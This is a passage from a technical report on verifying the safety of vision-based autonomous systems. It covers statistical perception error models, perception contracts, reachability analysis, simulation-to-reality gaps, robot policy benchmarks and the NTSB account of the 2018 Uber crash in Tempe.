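2. **Calculate an interval for each bin.** They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works even when the detector made no errors. To be 95 per cent confident in all of 20 bins at once, they divide the 5 per cent risk of error among them and calculate each interval at 99.75 per cent confidence.
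3. **Widen the interval.** They fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance to all the data. The difference between the curve's highest and lowest values within the bin is δ, and they extend the interval by δ at both ends.
4. **Find the worst case.** A program searches the intervals for the detection rates that make the system least safe. The result is a lower limit on the probability of avoiding a collision.

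Suppose the detector recognised the obstacle in all 100 images from one of the 20 bins. The interval from step 2 runs from 93.5 to 100 per cent, so the detector could still miss up to 6.5 per cent. If the fitted curve varies by 4 percentage points within the bin, the lower end falls to 89.5 per cent.

Wider bins contain more images, which narrows the intervals from step 2, but the detection rate also varies more within each bin, so step 3 adds more.

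Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with the detector YOLO11 and a stationary red car as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then did 500 runs with the brake controlling the car, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and 330 ended in a crash. This puts the true crash probability between 62 and 70 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The table shows which models gave a range consistent with this.

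| Perception error model | Range consistent with the test runs |
|---|---|
| **Estimated rates without intervals** | Never |
| **Intervals without widening (step 2 only)** | Only with narrow bins |
| **Intervals from the fitted curve alone** | Not with narrow bins |
| **Full method** | With every bin width tested |

Although the full method succeeded, its ranges became very wide in a test with an artificial detector when the bins were wide. A wide range may be too vague for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

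The guarantee also depends on δ being at least as large as the true variation within each bin, which can't be proved from the fitted curve. The interval calculation also assumes that the images are independent. Each approach produced about 360 images, many of which must have been nearly identical, so the data probably contained less information than 181,000 independent images would. The intervals apply only to the conditions in which the researchers collected the images, so they don't cover another type of obstacle or heavy rain.

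In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check for new conditions. They first calculate intervals for the error rates in the original environment and an upper limit β on the failure probability for any rates within those intervals. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the new rates also lie within the intervals.

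For example, suppose the original interval for a detection rate is 85 to 95 per cent, and the detector recognises 88 of 100 obstacles in the new environment. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the new rate lies within the interval is about 0.75, which leaves a probability of about 0.25 that the limit β does not apply. The risk outside the interval is unknown and could be as high as 1. With β = 0.02, the combined failure probability could therefore be as high as 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.265.

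Wider intervals are more likely to include the new rates, but they raise β because the worst case within them is worse. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and on a small car that has to climb a hill using camera images. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. The check happens before deployment, so engineers must have labelled data from the new environment by then. A change that begins during a drive would need a different method.

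## Deriving how accurate perception must be for the system to stay safe

The calculations in the previous section go from a module's error rates to a probability of failure. Engineers can also start from the requirement and work out how much perception error the rest of the system can tolerate. They can then specify the module's maximum error in metres or degrees, which they could not do in pixels.

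### The weakest assumption that guarantees safety

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues proposed looking for assumptions about the environment that would guarantee the requirement. Assuming an empty road may guarantee that a car keeps its distance from other objects, but it excludes nearly all driving. The weakest sufficient assumption excludes as little as possible. They add that the vehicle must be able to check the assumption while driving, and that a human operator may need to understand it. Engineers may therefore have to use a stronger assumption.

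In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption about perception for systems with a finite number of states.

1. **Check the controller.** They confirm that the system meets its requirement with perfect perception.
2. **Allow any output.** They remove the camera and the network, and let the controller receive any estimate at any time.
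3. **Work backwards from failure.** They mark every situation in which no later estimate could prevent a failure.
4. **Forbid the outputs that lead there.** The assumption permits all other outputs, right or wrong.

The simplified aircraft from the previous section holds its course when the network reports "straight" and otherwise turns away from the reported side by one class.

| True heading | Permitted outputs | Forbidden output |
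|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | All three | None |
| **Side A** | "Straight", "side A" | "Side B" |
| **Side B** | "Straight", "side B" | "Side A" |

Only 211 of TaxiNet's 3,333 errors break this assumption, the same ones that were behind every failure in the previous section.

An aircraft in operation cannot check the table directly, because it has no access to its true heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive a stricter assumption about the outputs alone. Suppose the aircraft starts either straight or on side A, and the network outputs side A twice. If the aircraft started on side A, it ends up on side B without failing, but if it started straight, the second turn makes it fail. A monitor that receives only the outputs has to reject the second one in both cases.

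### A perception contract for lane keeping

A perception contract is a bound on perception error, possibly varying with the state, that suffices for the system to meet its requirement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, write it as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates M(*x*) for each true state *x*. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the module's estimate is in M(*x*).
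- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if perception returns an arbitrary estimate from M(*x*) each time.

As an example, take a car that must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre. Its true offset is *x*, and the module's estimate is *x* + *e*. At each step the controller moves the car back by a fifth of the estimated offset, while wind *w* pushes it up to 0.1 metres either way. The next offset is

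*x′* = *x* − 0.2(*x* + *e*) + *w*

In the worst case the error and the wind both push the car outwards, so its distance from the centre is at most 0.8|*x*| + 0.2|*e*| + 0.1. This stays within 1 metre if

|*e*| ≤ 4.5 − 4|*x*|

| True distance from the centre | Tolerated error |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 4.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m |

If the car starts within the limit and every error satisfies the contract, it stays within the limit at every step. Even a very large error does no harm in a single step when the car is at the centre, but at the edge the module must detect at least half of the true offset, or the car will not steer hard enough to overcome the wind. A contract with the same bound at every position would have to cap the error at 0.5 metres, which would rule out some safe modules.

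An even weaker contract is possible. If the car is 1 metre to the right, an estimate more than 0.5 metres too far left is dangerous, but an estimate too far right only makes the car steer back harder. The car doesn't cross the opposite limit until that error exceeds 8.5 metres. The weakest contract permits errors from 4*x* − 4.5 to 4*x* + 4.5, with rightward errors counted as positive.

### Computing a contract for a real lane detector

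In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) computed contracts of this kind for LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, in a simulated electric car. The module estimates the car's heading and its offset from the lane centre.

1. **Divide the states into cells.** One version has 80 cells, each covering 0.3 metres of offset and 3 degrees of heading.
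2. **Find the module's typical output.** For each cell, they generate at least 300 images with known positions and fit a linear formula from the true values to LaneNet's estimates. The formula captures any systematic bias.
3. **Find the nearest dangerous estimate.** An optimisation program searches for the estimate closest to the typical output that would make the controller break the requirement. The contract permits every estimate closer than that.
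4. **Verify the rest of the system.** They replace LaneNet with the contract and use a program checker on the code for the controller and the vehicle.
5. **Test the module.** They run LaneNet on new images and count how many of its estimates the contract permits.

When the cells were smallest, over 90 per cent of LaneNet's estimates in several of them satisfied the contract. The estimates agreed with the contract more often when the test images showed only two-lane roads than when they also showed four-lane and six-lane roads.

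Agreement was very low near the lane centre, where the lane-keeping example tolerates the largest errors. This is because Hsieh and colleagues proved that the car stays in its lane by requiring that its tracking error, which combines offset and heading, never increase. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so any wrong estimate increases it. If the car in the example without wind must never move further from the centre, the bound likewise becomes |*e*| ≤ |*x*|, which is zero at the centre. Hsieh and colleagues consider these failures unimportant because the car is well positioned there. Still, an engineer who used this contract to decide where LaneNet needs retraining would spend effort on the safest part of the lane.

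### Light conditions for an automated landing

Li and colleagues also use the requirement to find the environments in which a contract can hold. In their main case study, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2,300 metres away and 120 metres up. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point.

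The researchers varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway. Their algorithm first fits a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the module's estimates. It then calculates every position the aircraft could reach if perception returned any estimate the contract allows. If any of these positions is outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the light conditions with the largest errors and fits a new contract. It stops when all reachable positions are inside the boxes, or when it finds starting positions from which the aircraft must leave the boxes.

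After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that guarantees a safe landing. Of 40,000 estimates sampled from the light conditions it had not removed, 92.4 per cent conformed to the contract. Which conditions it removed depended on the sun's angle as well as on brightness. It removed many with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, and also an area of nearly normal light, between 0.95 and 1.1, where glare from the sun hid the key points. At the same sun angles, it kept ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dimness.

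Simulations supported the division. All 30 landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions violated it.

A sample also leaves some uncertainty about the true conformance *p*. If a share *p̂* of *n* independent samples conforms, then with probability 1 − δ

*p* ≥ *p̂* − √(−ln δ / (2*n*))

With 40,000 samples and δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.9 percentage points, so *p* is at least 91.5 per cent. Strictly, the formula requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but here the same samples appear to have been used for both the fit and the bound. In a separate check on the 30 successful landings, about 98.6 per cent of their 30,000 estimates conformed to the contract.

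Even that figure does not meet the conditions of the proof. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, and an average of about 14 broke the contract. The proof covers a landing only if every estimate conforms, so it probably covered few of these landings, if any. One aircraft left the region that was calculated to contain it, although it still landed safely. The success of the other landings suggests that the system tolerates occasional violations, but this evidence comes from 30 simulations, not from the proof.

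The result was similar for a drone flying through gates, though conformance was much lower. Only 72.4 per cent of sampled estimates conformed, yet all 20 simulated flights in the accepted fog and light conditions were safe, so the conformance rate is not the probability of a safe run.

### Working backwards from the edge of the runway

The analysis in the landing study runs forwards from the starting positions. Reachability analysis can also run backwards from failure to find all the states that lead to it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) does this for a version of TaxiNet, counting an aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline as off the runway.

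1. **Lay a grid over the states.** It has 101 values each for the offset, the distance along the runway and the heading, or about a million points.
2. **Record the steering.** At each point, the X-Plane simulator draws the camera image, the network estimates the position, and the controller chooses a steering angle.
3. **Score each point.** The score is the distance to the edge of the runway, negative if the aircraft is already off it.
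4. **Look ahead.** Each point's value becomes the lower of its own score and the value of the place the aircraft will reach a moment later. Repeating this extends the calculation further into the future.
5. **Collect the failures.** Every point with a value of zero or less leads off the runway.

The final value at a point is the robustness value of the run that starts there. The calculation took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days for simulating each run separately, because the network processes one image per grid point and the runs share the results.

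Chakraborty and Bansal repeated the calculation with perfect perception. States that lead to failure only with the real network do so because of its errors. In the morning, an unusually large group of these states lay 110 metres along the runway, with the aircraft to the right of the centreline. In a simulated run from one of them, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway.

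The aircraft completed the run when the researchers covered the marking with a patch in the colour of the runway, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. But at 190 metres, an aircraft starting near the left edge stayed on the runway in the morning and left it at night because the network could not make out the centreline. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the marking failure once.

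The result is approximate, since the network could behave differently between grid points. Each calculation also covers only one time of day. A grid takes longer to compute with more variables. For an indoor robot with five, the same method took about 6.5 days. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates the values across different light and weather conditions. This makes it practical to analyse more conditions but adds a second learned approximation. The paper also uses the failures to train a detector that switches to a fallback controller.

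### Including the image in the proof

A proof about the real module needs a mathematical description of how each state produces an image. Two recent methods supply one in different ways.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the image from separate parts that rotate and shift with the state. If a pole leans between 40 and 45 degrees, some pixels show the pole at every angle in that range, others always show the background, and those near the pole's edges may show either. The method calculates upper and lower limits for every pixel, then for the controller's output, and then for the next state, and repeats this for several steps.

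*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* uses a small neural network to generate the images. Its inputs are the state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, each with a fixed range. The verifier considers every combination of values within those ranges and lets the values change at each step. The test system is an emergency brake, whose starting distances and speeds are divided into 10,000 cells.

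| | Geometric transformations | Stochastic world model |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Simulated cart with a pole, pendulum and two-link arm | Simulated car braking for a stationary obstacle |
| **What the proof establishes** | Limits that contain every state reachable over several steps | For 4,677 cells, the car stops in time for every image the model can generate |
| **Assumption about images** | The scene consists of known parts that move by known formulas | The model can generate the images the camera would produce |

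For the simple systems, the geometric assumption is almost exactly true because a program draws the images from a few shapes, but no such formula generates the images of a road. The limits also widen at each step, so they eventually become too loose to rule out a failure.

The world model can represent more complicated scenes, but less exactly. Its colour images scored 0.82 against unseen simulator images on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for an earlier image generator. There is no proof of how closely the model matches the simulator or a real camera.

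The colour analysis also found failures in 3,498 cells and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the researchers had not yet analysed them. A cell counts as failed if the search finds one unsafe run, so other starting points in the cell may be safe. In some cells the car may be too close to stop, whatever its network outputs.

Choosing a perception network because it is easy to verify could also make the car's estimates worse. With 10 hours of computing for each network, the researchers verified 120 cells using a simple network and 10 using a larger one. But the average distance error was 0.38 metres for the simple network and 0.17 metres for the larger one.

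### Proving safety and testing conformance

Engineers can prove mathematically that the car stays in its lane if its position error satisfies the contract, and the proof remains valid until they change the controller, the vehicle or the requirement. None of these methods proves that a particular module satisfies the contract in real conditions, such as at dusk on a wet road. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of the real network and camera infeasible, and Hsieh and colleagues offer only statistical evidence. The methods that include the image still need evidence that the real camera's images match the methods' description of them.

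A contract makes that evidence easier to collect because it sets a pass mark for a labelled test set, based on the vehicle's safety. But an average over the test set can hide the dangerous cases. In the lane-keeping example, a module whose errors reach 0.7 metres at every position in the lane satisfies the contract up to 0.95 metres from the centre. If only 1 per cent of test images come from further out, the module's conformance is at least 99 per cent, but the car can still cross the 1-metre limit if the module's errors and the wind keep pushing it the same way. Engineers therefore need to report conformance separately for each part of the lane and collect the most images where the contract is strictest.

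Engineers also need to repeat the test for each environment. Li and colleagues point out that their guarantees assume states and conditions in use follow the same distribution as those sampled. In fog that the samples did not include, the proof about the controller would still be correct, but the measured conformance might no longer apply. Simulated images add another difference between test and road conditions.

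*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts while the system is running. For each estimate, the method works out which true states are possible under the contract, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If the contract limits the error to 0.5 metres and the module puts the car 0.3 metres to the right of the centre, the controller has to allow for a true offset of 0.8 metres. This makes the car more cautious about errors within the contract but offers no protection against larger ones. The researchers also check conformance empirically, because the perception system depends on the environment in complex ways.

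## What a system model can miss

Most of the failures described so far happened in a simulator. A real vehicle may behave differently because the simulator gets the images or the motion wrong, or because nobody included a factor that matters on the road. Some systems have no separate perception module, which rules out part of the analysis.

### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated failures also happen in reality by repeating some of them with a real car. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from lidar scans and photographs. Both the simulated and the real car used the open-source driving software Apollo.

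In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, pauses and walks on. The search varied the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian were required to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. VerifAI, the search toolkit from the TaxiNet study, ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2 per cent violated this requirement.

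The researchers chose seven cases and ran each several times on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| **Safe, but close to unsafe cases** | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| **Clearly safe** | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 5 of 8 track runs (63 per cent) were unsafe, including one collision. For the cases that were safe in simulation, 1 of 15 track runs (7 per cent) was unsafe. The simulated and track results therefore matched in 19 of 23 runs, or 83 per cent. This overall figure is less informative than the separate rates, because calling every run safe would have been right in 17 of the 23 runs, or 74 per cent.

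Simulation was therefore useful for choosing what to test. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half for about 25 runs, so repeating all 1,294 simulations would have taken about 52 days. The success rates are uncertain. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 5 successes out of 8 would be 24 to 91 per cent. The researchers also left out a group of unsafe cases with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

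### Why the track results differed

Repeated runs of the same case varied widely. In one case, the smallest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. Some of this variation came from the experimental setup, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and GPS errors could shift the car's starting position.

To remove the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues used the recordings to work out when the dummy had really moved, then simulated those movements five times for each run. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. The simulated lidar may also have produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on a different computer.

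For the four runs with accurate GPS data, the researchers calculated the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two trajectories in space or time. It averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds between each real run and its simulations, compared with 1 to 4 among simulations of the same run. Engineers could transfer a safety guarantee from simulation to reality if the bound on this distance were small enough, but these deviations were too large.

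The researchers also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find their probable causes. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A matching result on the track therefore doesn't show that perception caused the failure.

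### A simulator can hide failures or invent them

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small real car with its digital copy on indoor tracks. They tested a modular system, which detects obstacles by lidar and passes their positions to a planner, and an end-to-end system, which uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

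| System and track | Real car | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modular, obstacles on and after a bend** | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| **End-to-end, same track** | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **End-to-end, unfamiliar room** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the first track, the simulator did not reproduce the modular system's real failures, and the end-to-end system failed in simulation but not in the real car. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator did not reproduce the end-to-end system's real failures either. Replacing only the simulated motion with a real car did not remove these differences, but using real sensor data did, so the simulated sensor data was their main cause.

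The researchers then gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, and all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded. Perception had therefore caused the four real failures, and the simulated lidar had been too clean to reveal them. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, similarly found that practitioners consider some simulators adequate for testing planning but not perception.

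Two kinds of test can agree in most scenarios even when one misses failures that the other finds. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one. The two simulators agreed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another, but most of the disagreements were in scenarios with failures. The simple simulator missed failures found by the detailed one more often than the reverse.

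### Simulators built from recordings

Building the simulator from real recordings can make its images more realistic. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until pictures of the blobs match the recorded ones, and can then draw the scene from new viewpoints.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rebuild a 450-metre residential street in Munich. An end-to-end network steered a real car along the street at 20 km/h, then a simulated one, three times each.

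| | Real street | Standard simulator images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs completed** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Share of the route completed** | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| **Share of positions outside the driving corridor** | 0% | – | 67.3% |

The reconstruction removed the false failures, but the simulated car was still outside the corridor two-thirds of the time, by 0.49 metres on average. If the car were required to stay in the corridor, each of those positions would be a counterexample that did not occur on the real street. The comparison covers one street with parked cars and no moving traffic.

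The measured gap between results on real and simulated images is often smaller when the car cannot leave the recorded path. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports that a driving network's average trajectory error was 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 to 1.15 metres on images from four simulators. But a search for failures tends to push the car off the path, where the simulator has to draw views that no camera recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes reconstructions as faithful "within captured corridors".

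A network may produce the same output on a real and a simulated image for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, alter an image as little as possible until the network's output changes by a set amount. The altered pixels show roughly which parts of the image the output depends on. For three perception tasks and ten image generators, similar outputs were at best a weak sign that the network relied on similar parts of the image. For example, a network may steer by the lane edges in the real image and by an oddity in the sky in the simulated one. The two steering angles can match until rain hides the lane edges.

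### Correcting simulated results with road tests

Engineers can also use simulation to make road tests more precise instead of replacing them. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with control variates, a statistical method that requires a simulation of every event driven on the road and of many more events of the same kind. The estimate is

real average + (average of the extra simulations − average of the matched simulations)

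Suppose the car strays 0.30 metres from the lane centre on average in 500 road events. It strays 0.25 metres in simulations of the same events and 0.28 metres in 10,000 extra simulations. The road events were slightly easier than usual, so the corrected estimate is 0.30 + (0.28 − 0.25) = 0.33 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With very many simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 19 per cent, so about a fifth as many road events would give the same precision. *Sim2Val* reports a high correlation for measures such as lane-centring error. The method is harder to use for collisions, because a few hundred road events may not include any.

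### Factors that nobody listed

The TaxiNet search varied six factors and kept others, such as the camera's mounting angle, fixed. Each run gives the robustness value for one combination of the six factors at that fixed angle. More runs can test more combinations, but they give no information about a different mounting angle.

Suppose 4,000 random runs had all been safe. The failure probability would be below 3/4,000, or 0.075 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for aircraft with a correctly mounted camera. If 1 per cent of real aircraft have a twisted camera and always fail, the overall failure rate is at least 1 per cent, more than 13 times that limit.

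A search can still find an unlisted factor that changes with a listed one. The TaxiNet search found the aircraft's shadow this way, because the shadow moved with the time of day.

Adding every suspected factor soon makes exhaustive testing impossible, because *k* factors with *n* values each have *n*^*k* combinations. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied 11 properties of a simulated robot, each with five levels of change. With the normal setting included, each property has six values, which gives 6¹¹, or about 363 million, combinations. The study changed one property at a time. This takes only 55 conditions for a set of tasks, but it cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when two properties change together. Testing every pair of changes to different properties would take 1,375 conditions.

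Random sampling avoids this growth if the aim is to estimate an average. The margin of error for 4,000 random runs is the same whether the program varies 6 factors or 60. But if a failure requires four particular conditions, each with a one-in-ten chance, it occurs in one run in 10,000, and 4,000 runs have a 67 per cent chance of missing it.

Field data can include factors that no one thought to simulate. But a condition that affects one trip in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 trips. If it does appear, engineers can identify it only if the vehicle recorded enough information. Recording enough can be difficult even in an organised test: Fremont and colleagues obtained accurate GPS trajectories for only 4 of their 23 track runs. Other road users may encounter the failure before the engineers know about it.

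Expert hazard analysis can start before the vehicle is on the road. Engineers go through each signal and ask what would happen if it were missing, late, frozen, too strong or too weak. For a camera, these questions lead to tests with black, delayed and frozen images. They are less helpful for finding problems with the content of an image, because experts may not know which features a network relies on. For example, an expert might list fog but have no reason to suspect a shadow. The analysis also doesn't provide probabilities, so engineers still need data to estimate the risk.

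### Systems without a separate perception module

An end-to-end policy turns sensor data directly into actions, without producing an estimate such as "car ahead, 40 m". Engineers can still search the whole system for failures, because the requirement is about the positions of the car and the obstacles. The search that placed obstacles on a winding track tested an end-to-end controller.

Engineers also need the missing estimate to measure a confusion matrix, write a perception contract, or compare perfect with always-wrong perception to find the region of uncertainty. Lambertenghi and colleagues could use true obstacle positions only with their modular system, so they could not tell whether the end-to-end car had misread the images or chosen the wrong action.

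One alternative is to replace the whole policy with a controller given the true state. If that controller succeeds, the task is possible. Cui and colleagues made sure that either such a controller or one of the tested policies had solved every condition in their benchmark.

Another is to change the image but not the physical scene. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to remove the robot's fingers from its wrist camera's picture but left them able to grasp objects. The success rates of two policies fell from about 95 per cent to 25.3 and 12.7 per cent. Removing the fingers from the other camera's picture made little difference. This experiment shows what a policy needs to see, but it still does not show whether a failure came from misinterpreting the image or choosing the wrong action.

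### Robot faults that leave the image unchanged

LIBERO-RIG tests vision-language-action models, networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It keeps the tasks the same and changes the robot's hardware. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 93.2 per cent with normal hardware to 76.7 per cent at the middle level of change and 50.9 per cent at the highest.

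Two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, have the same design, but OFT-Plus had extra training on visual changes. The table gives their success rates, averaged over all five levels.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| **Main camera turned** | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| **Main camera moved** | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| **Main camera's field of view** | 87.4% | 92.2% |
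| **Wrist camera moved and turned** | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| **Movement commands rotated** | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| **Movement commands too strong or weak** | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| **Control loop too fast or slow** | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped with changes to the main camera but not with the last three faults, which leave the image of a given scene unchanged. Cui and colleagues say OFT-Plus improved only for the camera's direction and position, although their figures also show a gain of almost five points for its field of view. Visual training didn't help with every visible change either, since the result for the wrist camera hardly changed.

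More varied images may not be enough, for example when a robot's commands are rotated by 25 degrees. A 10-centimetre movement then ends about 4 centimetres to the side. The first image looks normal, but the command that was right during training is now wrong. The robot can detect the error only from its own movement.

The form of the command also matters. X-VLA, which outputs a target position instead of a change in position, succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time with rotated commands, compared with 97.6 per cent without the rotation. The researchers suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors in successive changes can add up.

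All of these results come from one simulated robot arm. How well such results carry over to real robots depends partly on the simulator. *ReVeal* (2026) compared three ways of reconstructing real workspaces and found correlations of 0.773, 0.850 and 0.960 between simulated and real success.

### What closed-loop tests add

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) changes what the cameras show while the robot is working. One of its tests supplies out-of-date images from one camera. The arm has moved since the camera took each image, but the image is sharp and was correct at the time, so a test of single images would not detect the problem. The success rates of the six policies tested fell from 92.5–98.8 per cent to 16.6–34.5 per cent. According to the paper, none of ten earlier robot benchmarks covered this factor.

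The effect also depends on the task. On a real robot, when the policy π0.5 had to pick up and place an object, delaying one camera by a single planning cycle reduced its successes from ten out of ten to two out of ten. When it only had to move an object, it still succeeded in all ten attempts.

Closed-loop tests can also show that a policy succeeds for the wrong reason. In simulation, the policy FastWAM succeeded 93.4 per cent of the time when the target object was partly or completely hidden in the images, but only 4.75 per cent of the time when another object took the target's usual place. The policy had apparently learned where to reach instead of finding the object in the image.

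Suh and colleagues measured how the effect of a frozen image builds up. They compared the directions in which the robot moved with frozen and normal images, using a score of 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. With the wrist camera frozen, the median score was 0.99 to 1.00 during the first 20 steps but between −0.10 and 0.07 during steps 50 to 79, so a comparison of only the first 20 steps would have missed the failure.

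The experiments also recorded physical harm. With a black wrist-camera image from the start, π0.5 completed 21.3 per cent of its tasks, and with a frozen image it completed none. The frozen image led to sustained high contact force in 36 per cent of attempts, while the black image never did. A requirement that covers only task completion does not distinguish between these failures, so engineers also need to set a limit on contact force.

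## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Vehicles on public roads meet conditions that no researcher chose. After a crash, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the perception module's output from the seconds before it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and publishes findings on their causes. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, investigates possible defects in whole groups of vehicles. Until NHTSA closes such an investigation, the defect remains an allegation.

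### Changing labels in the 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (Dreossi and colleagues simulated a different Tempe collision, from 2017.) The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator on board. The road was dry and had street lighting. The nearest pedestrian crossing was 380 feet (116 metres) away.

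According to the NTSB, the software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that label, such as travelling along a lane. If the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still predict from the person's observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

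| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
| **5.2** | Other | Stays still |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Stays still |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and the left lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Stays still |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
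| **1.5** | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's successive positions showed that she was moving across the road, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, so it never used the one rule that could have predicted her crossing. The NTSB says the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

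A test that only checked whether the sensors detected an object would have given this system a good score, because it detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. A confusion matrix would have recorded the wrong labels, but not that the system discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, which might have done more harm than a constant wrong label.

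Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction could still have prevented the crash if braking had begun at once. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 40 metres to stop but was only 22 metres from the point of impact.

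The software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

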